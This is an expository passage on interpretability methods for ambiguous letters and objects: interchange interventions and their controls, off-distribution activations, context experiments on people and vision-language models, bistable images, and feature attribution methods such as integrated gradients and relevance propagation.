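*Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls this kind of replacement an interchange intervention. It treats mediation analysis as a special case of a broader test of whether a network has the same causal structure as a simpler model. The two toy networks can serve as the simpler models here.

In the GPT-2 study, Vig and colleagues measured the effect on the model's output, the pronoun. For an ambiguous letter, the readout $L$ has to be the representation of the letter itself, because changing the word can change the output even in a network that selects late.

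### Swapping the word in the toy networks

On T_E, the revising network has the THE unit at 0.99, the CAT unit at 0.01, and the letter H at 0.97. If we give the word units the values they have on C_T and leave everything else unchanged, the third layer multiplies 0.25 by 0.01 for H and 0.75 by 0.99 for A, giving 0.0025 and 0.7425. The probability of H therefore drops to 0.003. The indirect effect is −0.97, which is the whole effect of changing the context. The direct effect is zero because the outer letters can affect the revised letter only through the word units.

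The pooling network has no word units to change, so suppose we add a THE unit and a CAT unit that take input from the outer letters but have no outgoing connections. A probe could decode the word perfectly from these units. Setting them to their C_T values leaves the probability of H at 0.97. The indirect effect is zero and the direct effect is −0.97.

To model late selection, we can disconnect the revising network's word units from the letter layer and connect them to a separate output stage. The same swap then changes the answer from H to A, but the letter layer's probability for H stays at 0.25.

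A trained network may well mix these strategies. Suppose the outer letters supply half of the contextual evidence directly and the word units supply the other half. Swapping the word on T_E lowers the log-odds of H from 3.50 to −1.10, and the probability from 0.97 to 0.25. The indirect and direct effects are then −0.72 each, and their sum exceeds the total effect of −0.97. Pearl shows that in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from $c'$ back to $c$, which here gives −0.72 − 0.25 = −0.97. The direct and indirect effects do add up to the total in a linear system, and the network is linear in log-odds, where each route contributes −4.60 to a total of −9.19 (the last digit differs because of rounding). Log-odds are therefore the better scale for estimating what share of the effect passes through the high-level representation. Vig and colleagues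 found that direct and indirect effects on gender bias did roughly add up to the total, which surprised them because their model was non-linear.

### Controls for the swap

We know what every unit does in the toy networks, but in a trained network a large drop in the probability of H could have other causes, which the experimenter has to rule out.

When a network reads C_T as CAT, its high-level activation may already include the conclusion that the middle letter is an A, possibly reached by pooling. Copying this activation into the T_E run would then bring in that conclusion along with the word. The experimenter can prevent this by covering the smudge when computing both $H(c)$ and $H(c')$, so that these activations depend only on the context. The toy word units already meet this condition because they ignore the middle letter. In an image, the cover is itself an unusual input, so the result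 should hold for several kinds of cover, such as a grey square, a blur or a piece of background.

**The experiment has to hold the neighbouring evidence fixed.** Otherwise, the pooling network can look exactly like the revising one. The original version of the pooling network has no word units, but a probe can still read the word from the units for the outer letters. If a researcher labels that pattern "the word representation" and sets it to its C_T value, this amounts to changing the T and the E into a C and a T, so the probability of H drops to 0.003. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, lists replacing several correlated variables at once among the main risks of such experiments.

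Researchers can fix this by keeping the neighbours' low-level activations at their T_E values wherever they feed into the letter. Pearl's general method for this is the path-specific effect, in which the change travels along chosen connections while every other connection carries its original value. Such effects are often impossible to estimate from data on people, but, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, researchers can compute them in a network because they know every parameter. However, if the word CAT also sharpened the network's representation of the C, and the sharper C then influenced its representation of the smudge, holding the C fixed would hide that part of the top-down effect.

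The effect of swapping in a word representation should be compared with the effects of other changes of equal size, because a big enough disturbance anywhere in a network may upset its reading of a letter. The usual comparison adds a random vector as long as $H(c') - H(c)$. This is a weak control because in a vector of 768 numbers, a common size in transformers, a random direction has on average only about 3% of its length along any one direction that the letter depends on. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also copying in unrelated states from other runs. For the smudge, one good choice would be the word representation from S_E, which should leave the H in place because SHE also contains an H. Another would be the representation of a word with no bearing on H or A. If these swaps change the network's reading of the letter as much as the CAT representation does, the effect has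 little to do with the word.

**We can check whether later layers use the revised part.** The third layer of the revising network is also its last, so calling it a letter representation rather than an output is partly a matter of labels. Suppose we add a fourth layer that computes the probability that the middle letter is a vowel. If this layer uses the revised letter, that probability is 0.03 on T_E and rises to 0.997 when we swap the word. We then keep the swapped word but reset the letter layer to 0.97 for H. If the probability of a vowel returns to 0.03, the word had its effect through the letter. If it stays high, the fourth layer was using the word directly, and the change in the letter had no effect.

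### Activations that the network would never produce

A swap can show how a network normally works only if the network responds to the altered activations as it would to natural ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily interventions break this condition. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, although both values occur in natural activations. Grant and colleagues also tested three popular intervention methods on trained models, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. Some of these differences lie in directions that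 do not affect later layers, so they do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

A small constructed network with three hidden units and two classes shows how a difference can mislead. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B, which should make the network classify it as class A. This works for both class B activations in the example. In one case, however, the only hidden unit active after the intervention is one that stays inactive for every natural input, so the network reaches the expected answer by a route it never uses on natural inputs.

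Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class A activations. This removes the misleading result, but with their numbers it also removes the other result, even though that one works through a unit that natural class A inputs also use. Both results disappear because both altered activations end up halfway between the two natural ones, and the network does not assign this midpoint to class A. The midpoint also may not be natural itself, since it is only an average of natural activations.

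This problem is inherent in the ambiguous-letter experiment, because the test combines the representation of the word CAT with the outer letters T and E, a combination that normal inputs never produce. Holding the neighbouring evidence fixed therefore conflicts with keeping the activations natural. An experimenter can check that the word representation is natural by itself, and can also try a milder swap. On the mixed frame T_T, the toy word units are at 0.5 each. Giving them these values on T_E should lower the probability of H to 0.25. If a trained network responds smoothly to mild and strong swaps, the effect is less likely to come from a hidden route that switches on only under extreme conditions.

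One possible safeguard is to measure how far an altered activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score language models' answers, flags activations more than two units away by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of natural values. It labels a flagged activation "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score. A successful swap will nearly always pass that threshold, so whether it gets the label depends almost entirely on distance.

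In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from natural activations can identify interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could activate during an intervention. Liu and Chen switched them off to see which successes depended on them. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the model, the task and the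 kind of pathway.

Liu and Chen got better results with a test further downstream. They forced each later unit to stay within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual units out of their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

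They then applied the test to the same models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds depended on units outside their usual range. This is reassuring about only one kind of error, because in the planted models the same measure caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved out-of-range units but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations. A swap that puts CAT between T and E is an unusual combination, so it could be the kind of error the test mostly misses. The evidence also comes from language models making simple grammatical choices, not from networks that process images.

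### Who decides what counts as high-level

To apply the mediation formula, a researcher must choose which activations are $H$ and which are $L$. Mueller and colleagues describe the main options for intervening, which are the full output of a layer, single neurons or attention heads, and directions that combine many neurons. Swapping a full layer would replace the word and the letters together. Single neurons are easy to change, but a feature such as "the word is CAT" may not correspond to any one of them. Directions can capture such a feature more precisely, but finding them requires training an additional model on the activations, which gives the researcher more freedom to find what they expect.

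The test is uninformative if the mapping between network and algorithm is too flexible. Grant and colleagues cite a result by Denis Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear mapping can align any network with any algorithm. Such a mapping could match the pooling network to an algorithm in which the words THE and CAT revise the interpretation of the letter.

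Linear methods can also mislead. Distributed alignment search finds directions that behave like a chosen variable by training them so that swapping them produces the expected answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that drove units out of range, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. On GPT-2, a penalty for unusual downstream activity brought the share below 5%. Even so, a successful swap is poor evidence that the network normally uses the direction, because the direction was chosen to make the swap work.

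It would be safer to define what counts as a word or letter representation before running any swap, using tests that don't involve the ambiguous part. A representation of the word CAT should be much the same for CAT and cat, which differ in most of their strokes. A representation of the letter H should respond to a clear H in a meaningless string as well as in THE; otherwise it may actually represent the word. These tests narrow the choice of definitions but don't settle it, because a unit that responds to C and T in any typeface could still count as either a word unit or a letter-pair detector.

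### Backup pathways that hide an effect

An intervention can also fail to detect top-down resolution. *The Hydra Effect* describes self-repair in language models, in which other components compensate for one that has been removed. The total effect of removing a component can therefore be small even though the component matters in normal operation.

Suppose the revising network has a second pair of word units that act only when the first pair is inactive. If we set the first pair to zero, the second takes over, and the letter H stays at 0.97. An experimenter who only removes activations would wrongly conclude that the word has no influence. Giving the first pair its C_T values avoids this error, because the pair is then active and the backup stays off. This is one reason to prefer swapping to removal.

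Swapping fails in a different way if both pairs are always active and each supplies half of the contextual evidence. Swapping one pair lowers the probability of H to 0.25, the same probability the half-pooling network produced. The experimenter might then attribute the remaining effect to pooling when it comes from word units they haven't found. Only swapping both pairs together lowers the probability to 0.003.

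*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a method from Vansteelandt and Daniel for networks that may have several mediators. The method measures the effect through each mediator without assuming which acts first, but it works only for mediators that researchers have already identified. In the downstream test, forcing some units into their usual range may also cause later units to compensate, which can distort the result, as Liu and Chen acknowledge.

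If a swap changes the letter and the controls hold, the high-level representation can influence the letter under conditions close to normal. If the letter doesn't change, the result is weaker evidence, because it rules out influence only through the route the experimenter changed.

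## Behavioural experiments with the same ambiguous input in different contexts

In a behavioural experiment, the experimenter keeps the pixels of the ambiguous part fixed, changes the surroundings or the question, and measures how the answer changes. This requires only the network's answers, whereas swapping the word representation inside a network requires access to its activations. Outside researchers can therefore run the same test on people and on commercial models whose activations they cannot see.

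For the smudged letter, let $s$ be the ink and $c_1$ and $c_2$ two frames. The size of the context effect is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(H \mid s, c_1)}{p(A \mid s, c_1)} - \log\frac{p(H \mid s, c_2)}{p(A \mid s, c_2)}$$

In the pooling network, replacing C_T with T_E has an effect of 9.20. To find how much of this comes from T_E pushing the answer towards H and how much from C_T pushing it towards A, we also need the log-odds for the smudge by itself. Here they lie halfway between its log-odds in the two frames, so each frame accounts for half of the effect.

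A network could pass this test by ignoring the smudge and naming whatever letter usually stands between T and E. The experimenter can check for this by covering the smudge or varying it. Between T and E, the correct probability of H is 0.99 with the smudge covered, 0.97 when the ink favours A by 3 to 1, and 0.997 when it favours H by 3 to 1. These values are so close that a network using only the frame would look almost perfect. Weaker frames give a clearer test because the values are further apart. With a frame that favours H by only 3 to 1, the correct probabilities in the same three cases are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.90.

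### Objects with and without their surroundings

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) ran ten experiments of this kind with photographs, each on 80 people. Participants saw a box marking where the target would appear, then the photograph, usually for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word naming the target. The targets came from 55 categories and four size ranges.

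With the surroundings removed, people named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole photograph multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest. In images of 1024 by 1280 pixels, blurring the surroundings with a standard deviation of up to 8 pixels made no detectable difference, and the benefit of showing them disappeared only at 32 pixels.

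People did slightly worse than with no background when a texture with the same low-level statistics but no recognisable content replaced the original background. They also did worse than with no background when the object was pasted into a photograph from a different category. Pasting creates artificial edges and wrong relative sizes, and even a matching new background helped less than the original one. These flaws should be similar for matching and mismatching backgrounds, so they don't explain why only the mismatching ones lowered accuracy. People seem to use what the surroundings depict, not just their colours and textures.

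Zhang and colleagues built a network called CATNet, which processes the whole photograph and an enlarged view of the target in parallel streams, then combines them over several time steps. They trained it only on unaltered photographs. Showing it the full surroundings multiplied its accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by 1.05 for the largest. Mismatched backgrounds lowered its accuracy, while textures raised it slightly, but only for the smallest objects. The table gives average accuracy over all conditions in five of the experiments. It includes two older networks that Zhang and colleagues adapted to the task: DeepLab, which labels every pixel, and YOLO3, an object detector.

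| What varied in the surroundings | People | CATNet | DeepLab | YOLO3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Amount of blur | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Texture only | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled pieces | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Taken from another photograph | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

People could type any word while the networks chose among 55 categories, so their absolute accuracies aren't strictly comparable. The pattern across conditions is more informative, and there CATNet's accuracy correlated with people's at between 0.87 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues write that CATNet outperformed both older networks, but DeepLab did better in the first experiment.

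CATNet computes its features for the target from the enlarged view alone, which excludes nearly all the surroundings. Context can change how much weight the network gives each feature, but not the features themselves. CATNet still showed much of the human pattern, so a network can show a roughly human context effect without context changing its low-level representation of the target.

People may use context differently from networks. Zhang and colleagues showed participants a patterned image immediately after the photograph, which researchers think interrupts recurrent and top-down processing. This reduced the benefit of context for exposures of 50 to 100 milliseconds without impairing recognition of the object on its own. Such experiments constrain theories of human vision, but they have no direct equivalent for a network that processes each image in a single pass.

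### A network that only adds up patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge published a result in 2019 that seems to point the other way. Their BagNets divide an image into small overlapping patches, compute from each patch alone how strongly it supports each category, and average the results:

$$z_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e_k(p_n)$$

Here $e_k(p_n)$ is the evidence for category $k$ from patch $p_n$, and the network picks the category with the highest $z_k$. It does not use information about where the patches are or how they fit together. Even so, BagNets came close to the accuracy of contemporary networks on ImageNet.

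This shows how little context ImageNet required. If a network can score well by adding up isolated patches, ImageNet accuracy alone can't show whether other networks do anything more, because a network that relates every part of the image to every other part could get the same score.

BagNets use context in the sense that the background can affect the answer. For example, a patch of grass can count as evidence for a cow. Zhang and colleagues cite Brendel and Bethge's work to support the claim that networks depend strongly on context. But the grass can't change how a BagNet interprets an ambiguous brown patch, because $e_k$ for that patch depends on nothing outside it. A BagNet is therefore a working example of late selection, because its answer is determined only in the final sum.

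### Scene context in current models

Most recent experiments test vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. Typically, a vision encoder turns the image into one vector per patch, and a language model processes these vectors together with the prompt.

*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these models on photographs in which an image generator had replaced one object. The new object fitted the scene well, moderately or badly, and the model had to name the object at a given location. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 0.8 for the original objects, 0.5 for well-fitting replacements and 0.4 for moderately or badly fitting ones. Models did at least as well as on the original objects when the generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, so the image generation itself doesn't seem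 to explain the drop.

This comparison changed the object and kept the scene the same, so it isn't yet a context swap, and the replacements may simply be harder to name. Merlo and colleagues also added visual noise to the surroundings only, which leaves the target's pixels unchanged. For objects that fitted the scene badly, accuracy kept rising as the noise increased, so the clear scene had been lowering accuracy. For most other objects, accuracy was highest with moderate noise. Noise everywhere except on the target also marks the target's location, which may explain part of the improvement in both cases.

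Moderate noise on the target had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell to about 0.5 for the original objects and their same-category replacements, and almost to zero for everything else. This could mean that the models guessed whatever normally appears in that place, which is right only when the normal object is there. But accuracy was similar when the noise covered the whole image, so the original objects may just have been easier to make out. The strongest noise gives better evidence of context use, because when it fully obscured the target, answers matched the original object more closely if the surroundings were still clear.

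In LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, correct answers for noisy targets were also closer in meaning to the name of the scene than correct answers for clear targets. Merlo and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards relying on context. Some of the difference could be a selection effect, because the objects a model still identifies correctly under heavy noise are those that are easy to guess from the scene.

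An experiment in *ORIC* (2025) keeps each image the same and changes only the question. It starts with 50 questions about whether an object is in a picture, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The experiment then replaces the object in each question without changing the correct answer. The new yes questions are about objects that are present but out of place, and the new no questions are about objects that are absent but would be expected in the scene. Models that did well on the original questions did much worse on the new ones.

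*ORIC* also includes scores from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On average, CLIP rated the missing objects as a better match for the pictures (22.87) than the out-of-place objects that were present (20.77). In these cases, context overrode the local evidence instead of resolving an ambiguity in it.

Like models, people did worse with mismatching backgrounds. Rajaei, Cichy and Soltanian-Zadeh (2026) report this similarity between people and vision-language models in *VLMs using language-guided inference capture context-sensitivity of human object recognition behavior*.

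### Mooney images

Mooney images are a harder test than photographs because almost every edge in them is ambiguous. *Modeling the Effects of Language on Visual Perception with Deep Learning* (Gopal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with existing data from people who had either named the object in such images freely, named it after a hint about its general category, or chosen from 15 options. For a picture of cheese, accuracy was 25% with free naming, 60% with the hint "foodstuff" and 95% with the list.

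Gopal and colleagues tested 53 networks trained on ImageNet and 22 versions of CLIP. Networks that were better at ImageNet tended to be better at Mooney images too, but they remained less accurate than people. InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, exceeded human accuracy when it received the same prompts as the participants. Its errors also resembled theirs. The measure for this was Cohen's kappa,

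$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. InstructBLIP agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

The result has a simpler explanation than language modulating visual perception, which is how Gopal and colleagues describe it. Suppose that, from the blobs alone, the probabilities are 0.40 for a sponge, 0.35 for a brick and 0.25 for cheese. Crossing out everything that isn't food leaves cheese, even though the representation of the blobs hasn't changed. The human data for the cheese picture fit this explanation too, since the list of options helped more than the hint. The comparison between networks is also uneven, because InstructBLIP answered in words, while for the other networks Gopal and colleagues trained a separate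 classifier on ordinary photographs and applied it to those networks' activations.

Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) report in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness at recognizing reversed-contrast and two-tone Mooney faces* that convolutional networks also perform poorly on Mooney faces. Like the networks in Gopal and colleagues' study, they may fail because they have never seen such images, so their failure doesn't show that they can't use context. The before-and-after experiment is a better test because it keeps the Mooney image the same and adds only knowledge of the original photograph.

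In *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, children and adults saw each photograph immediately before its two-tone version. Adults then recognised the two-tone image involuntarily, but children younger than about seven to nine did not. The best of the study's three networks behaved much like four- to five-year-olds.

*Neural and Computational Mechanisms Underlying One-shot Perceptual Learning in Humans* describes a vision transformer with an added memory and top-down feedback that reproduced and predicted human behaviour after a single viewing. The model also outperformed leading models that lacked a comparable module for prior knowledge, according to a press release from NYU Langone, the researchers' medical centre. The other models may have done worse only because they lacked a memory, so this comparison doesn't show whether the feedback was necessary.

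### Bistable images

A bistable image, such as the duck-rabbit, is ambiguous as a whole, so the context has to come from the prompt.

Panagopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested 12 vision-language models on 29 bistable images. According to the summary in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the models typically favoured one interpretation of an image. Rotating the image affected which one they favoured, but most other changes to it had little effect. Small changes to the wording of the prompt could change the answer substantially.

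In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) examined the effect of the prompt more closely in one model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, using 83 bistable images and 40 captions for each. With neutral prompts such as "What is in this image?", the model clearly favoured one interpretation for 38 images. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither interpretation. Every caption for a Necker cube, the line drawing that people can see from above or from below, was "a wireframe drawing of a cube" or something similar.

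Agate then asked about those ten images again with a forced choice between the two interpretations. The model now chose an interpretation for all ten. It favoured one answer by at least 70 to 30 on seven images and split its answers about evenly on the other three, which were all Necker cubes.

Agate infers that the model had information about both interpretations but didn't report it under neutral prompts. The forced choices alone are weak evidence for this. A model that must answer "above" or "below" will give one of those answers regardless of what it has extracted from the picture, and pure guessing would also produce an even split. Agate therefore also examined the model's internals and found that both interpretations of most images were active together.

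AmbiBench, from Ma and colleagues (2026), is a much larger collection of 2,238 ambiguous images. Agate reports that Ma and colleagues raised the accuracy of InternVL3-2B, a small vision-language model, from 29% to 42% by amplifying attention heads that they associate with switching between interpretations. This shows that these heads can affect the answer, but Ma and colleagues measured the gain at the output, so it is compatible with late selection.

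### Famous pictures and memorisation

The duck-rabbit has been in print since the nineteenth century, and vision-language models train on vast numbers of images and captions from the internet, so a model may have learned what people write about the picture. If it answers "duck" or "rabbit" because it has matched the drawing to a caption from its training data, its answer is weak evidence of how it resolves ambiguity.

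Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, describe a version of this problem with classic illusions. Models often give the accepted answer for the original image, then repeat it after researchers invert the feature that causes the illusion, although people can easily see the change. Takatsuki and colleagues cite similar failures on images that only look like well-known illusions. In both cases the answer stays the same when the local evidence changes, whereas a context experiment needs to test whether the answer changes with context when the local evidence stays the same.

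To reduce the problem, Takatsuki and colleagues generated 50 new images with a method called Visual Anagrams. Each was meant to look like one animal in one orientation and a different animal after a quarter turn. At angles in between, neither animal clearly dominates. The model's preferred answer reversed at some angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 images, depending on the model. The later averages include only these images, which were already known to be ambiguous for the model in question.

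Takatsuki and colleagues then added hints to the prompt. "It's Easter" made rabbit answers more likely, as it does in people, and so did "It starts with 'r'". Neither hint had much effect on matched pictures that showed only a duck. This control, which Agate's forced-choice experiment lacked, shows that the image had to support the answer and that the models weren't simply repeating the hint.

The spelling hints worked better than the hints about meaning, which makes it harder to interpret the result as a change in how the model processes the picture. The first letter of an animal's name has nothing to do with the animal's shape, so such a hint would most directly affect the choice of the next word. The letter could also suggest the word "rabbit", which could then influence how the model processes the image, but the behavioural result gives no reason to prefer this less direct explanation.

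The models also tended to name only one animal. Near the angle where the two interpretations were balanced, they gave answers naming several animals about 10% of the probability among the continuations that Takatsuki and colleagues examined. For pictures of a duck next to a rabbit, that figure was at least 98%. When asked how many objects were in the ambiguous images, the models usually answered one. People also report one interpretation at a time, but a system that holds both until it has to answer would produce the same reports.

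Memorisation can still affect results on new images. A generated duck-rabbit may resemble the famous drawing, and the generator itself learned from existing pictures. The problem extends beyond illusions to photographs. Merlo and colleagues acknowledge that their original photographs may have been in the models' training data. The versions in which they replaced an object partly avoid this, because nobody had published those combinations of object and scene before.

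### Why a context effect fits every account

A model that adds up evidence from patches can reproduce the main results on objects in photographs. Suppose each patch of an object adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the correct name, and matching surroundings add 3 in total. For a small object with 5 patches, the probability of the correct name is 0.62 without surroundings and 0.97 with them. For a large object with 50 patches, it is 0.99 without surroundings, so they can hardly improve it. Mismatching surroundings that subtract 3 reduce the probabilities to 0.08 for the small object and 0.88 for the large one. Context therefore helps small objects most, and the wrong context hurts, even though the surroundings don't change how the model interprets any patch.

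Pooling and top-down resolution predict the same pattern, and making the experiment larger or the images newer doesn't help with this.

Behaviour can still rule out particular models. A model that only adds up patches ignores their arrangement, so moving large pieces of background around should have little effect on it. When Zhang and colleagues cut the photographs into 16 pieces and shuffled all but the one with the target, people's accuracy fell, so people must use more than a sum of patches. CATNet's accuracy fell only when the photographs were cut into 64 pieces. These pieces were about 50 pixels wide in the network's input, and the cuts would have broken up many of the background objects, so the drop is weaker evidence that CATNet uses arrangement. Even clear sensitivity to arrangement would rule out only the crudest kind of pooling, because low-level features can also carry information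 about where things are.

Asking a model whether the smudged letter's two uprights touch, as well as which letter it is, would give slightly more evidence about the mechanism. If the frame changes the name of the letter but not the report about the uprights, late selection becomes more plausible. If it changes both, the frame may have altered the representation of the strokes, through pooling or through top-down influence from the word. But the description of the strokes is also an output, so a vision-language model could settle on A first and then describe the uprights to match.

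## Feature attribution studies that trace an interpretation to its sources

A feature attribution method divides credit for one of a network's answers among the input pixels or the network's internal parts. For the smudge in T_E, it might give most of the credit for H to the T and the E, and a small negative amount to the smudge's own ink. Behavioural experiments can measure how much the context changes the answer. Attribution to internal parts could in principle also show how the contextual information reached the answer.

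### Three ways to divide the credit

The simplest measure of a pixel's importance is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $f$ rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit even though the output would be 0 without it. Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the real input $x$:

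$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The credits of all the inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in output between the real input and the baseline.

For the smudge, let $F$ be the log-odds for H and let the baseline be three blank positions, with log-odds of 0. The pooling network adds its inputs, so its gradients are constant. Integrated gradients therefore assigns +2.30 to the T, +2.30 to the E and −1.10 to the ink, for a total of 3.50. With a scanned page, the result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the black ink receives no attribution and the white paper around it receives all of it.

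Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's score for an answer and passes it back one layer at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributes to the input of unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions, then

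$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that has already arrived at unit $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

We can apply this rule to the revising network by writing its third layer as a sum of log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and rescaling. The score of 3.50 then splits into +4.60 for the word units and −1.10 for the letter values based on the strokes. The word units pass 2.30 back to each outer letter. The outer letters and the ink get the same credits as before, but this method also gives a credit for the word.

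Direct logit attribution suits transformers, where every component adds a vector $o_c$ to the residual stream. Apart from a final normalisation step, the output scores (logits) are weighted sums of that stream, so the log-odds for H split into one term per component:

$$s_H - s_A = \sum_c (w_H - w_A) \cdot o_c$$

Here $w_H$ and $w_A$ are the output weights for the two letters. Suppose a transformer computes the same log-odds as the toy networks. Direct logit attribution assigns −1.10 to the component that encodes the strokes and +4.60 to the attention head that brings the contextual evidence to the smudge's position. The head gets the same score whether it reads the T and the E directly or reads a representation of THE built by an earlier component. That earlier component gets a score of zero because its output affects the log-odds only through the head. Direct logit attribution therefore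 misses every indirect effect, including the effect of a word representation on a letter.

### The same credit for different routes

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same credits, even if they work differently inside. They call this implementation invariance and have a good reason for it. Training can arrive at different weights that compute the same function, and a user who wants to know which pixels matter shouldn't get different answers. But the pooling network and the revising network also compute the same function, so integrated gradients must give them the same credits and can't be used to distinguish them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists two other popular methods, SmoothGrad and SHAP, as also implementation invariant.

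The table shows the credits in the three toy networks for T_E. The pooling network here includes the word units with no outgoing connections.

| Credit for H in T_E | Pooling | Top-down | Late selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer letters together | +4.60 | +4.60 | +4.60 |
| Ink | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Word units, tracing back from the answer | 0 | +4.60 | +4.60 |
| Word units, tracing back from the letter's representation | 0 | +4.60 | 0 |

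Only the last row identifies top-down resolution. To get it, a researcher has to start the trace at the network's representation of the ambiguous part instead of at its answer, and has to know which units represent the word. Most attribution studies start at the answer. In one of Sundararajan and colleagues' examples, the pixels credited for the label "cabbage butterfly" include some on the leaf under the butterfly. The leaf therefore affected the answer, but it may have done so by changing how the network represented the wings or simply by adding to the score for a butterfly, as a patch of grass adds to the score for a cow in a BagNet.

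Relevance propagation doesn't satisfy implementation invariance, so its pixel credits can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Such a difference may come from unimportant details of how the networks are built, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so it isn't reliable evidence of how either network reached its interpretation.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

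A more basic problem is that some attribution maps barely reflect the network they are supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes. One test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, or shuffles the weights of a layer, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a network on the same images with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change a lot in both tests.

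According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues passed fully. For a handwritten zero, most methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced sensible-looking maps of the digit even for a network that was trained on random labels and classified no better than chance.

Adebayo and colleagues compare saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs neither a trained model nor training data. An edge detector applied to T_E would highlight the outlines of all three letters. The bright T and E would not be evidence that the network uses context, because they would be just as bright if the network did not use them.

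People can also misread attribution maps without noticing. Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture, and asked 25 participants per explanation method to judge from an explanation whether the border had affected the answer. With integrated gradients, participants recognised the border's influence 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled it out 49.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50% for both. They were also the most confident group, at about 77%. If the maps used the common black baseline, this result isn't surprising, because the method then assigns no attribution to black pixels, whether they belong to a border or to ink.

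Tests on real networks cannot easily show which attribution maps are right. A popular test alters the pixels given the most credit and measures how far the score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the credit falls inside a box around the object. This test is particularly bad for studying context because it would penalise a method for correctly crediting the leaf under the butterfly.

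### Restricting the trace to one concept

Achtibat and colleagues' own method, concept relevance propagation, gets closer to the last row of the table. It treats a channel in a convolutional network as a concept, such as fur, and blocks all the relevance in that layer except what passes through the chosen channels. For a set $\theta_l$ of chosen units in layer $l$, the rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

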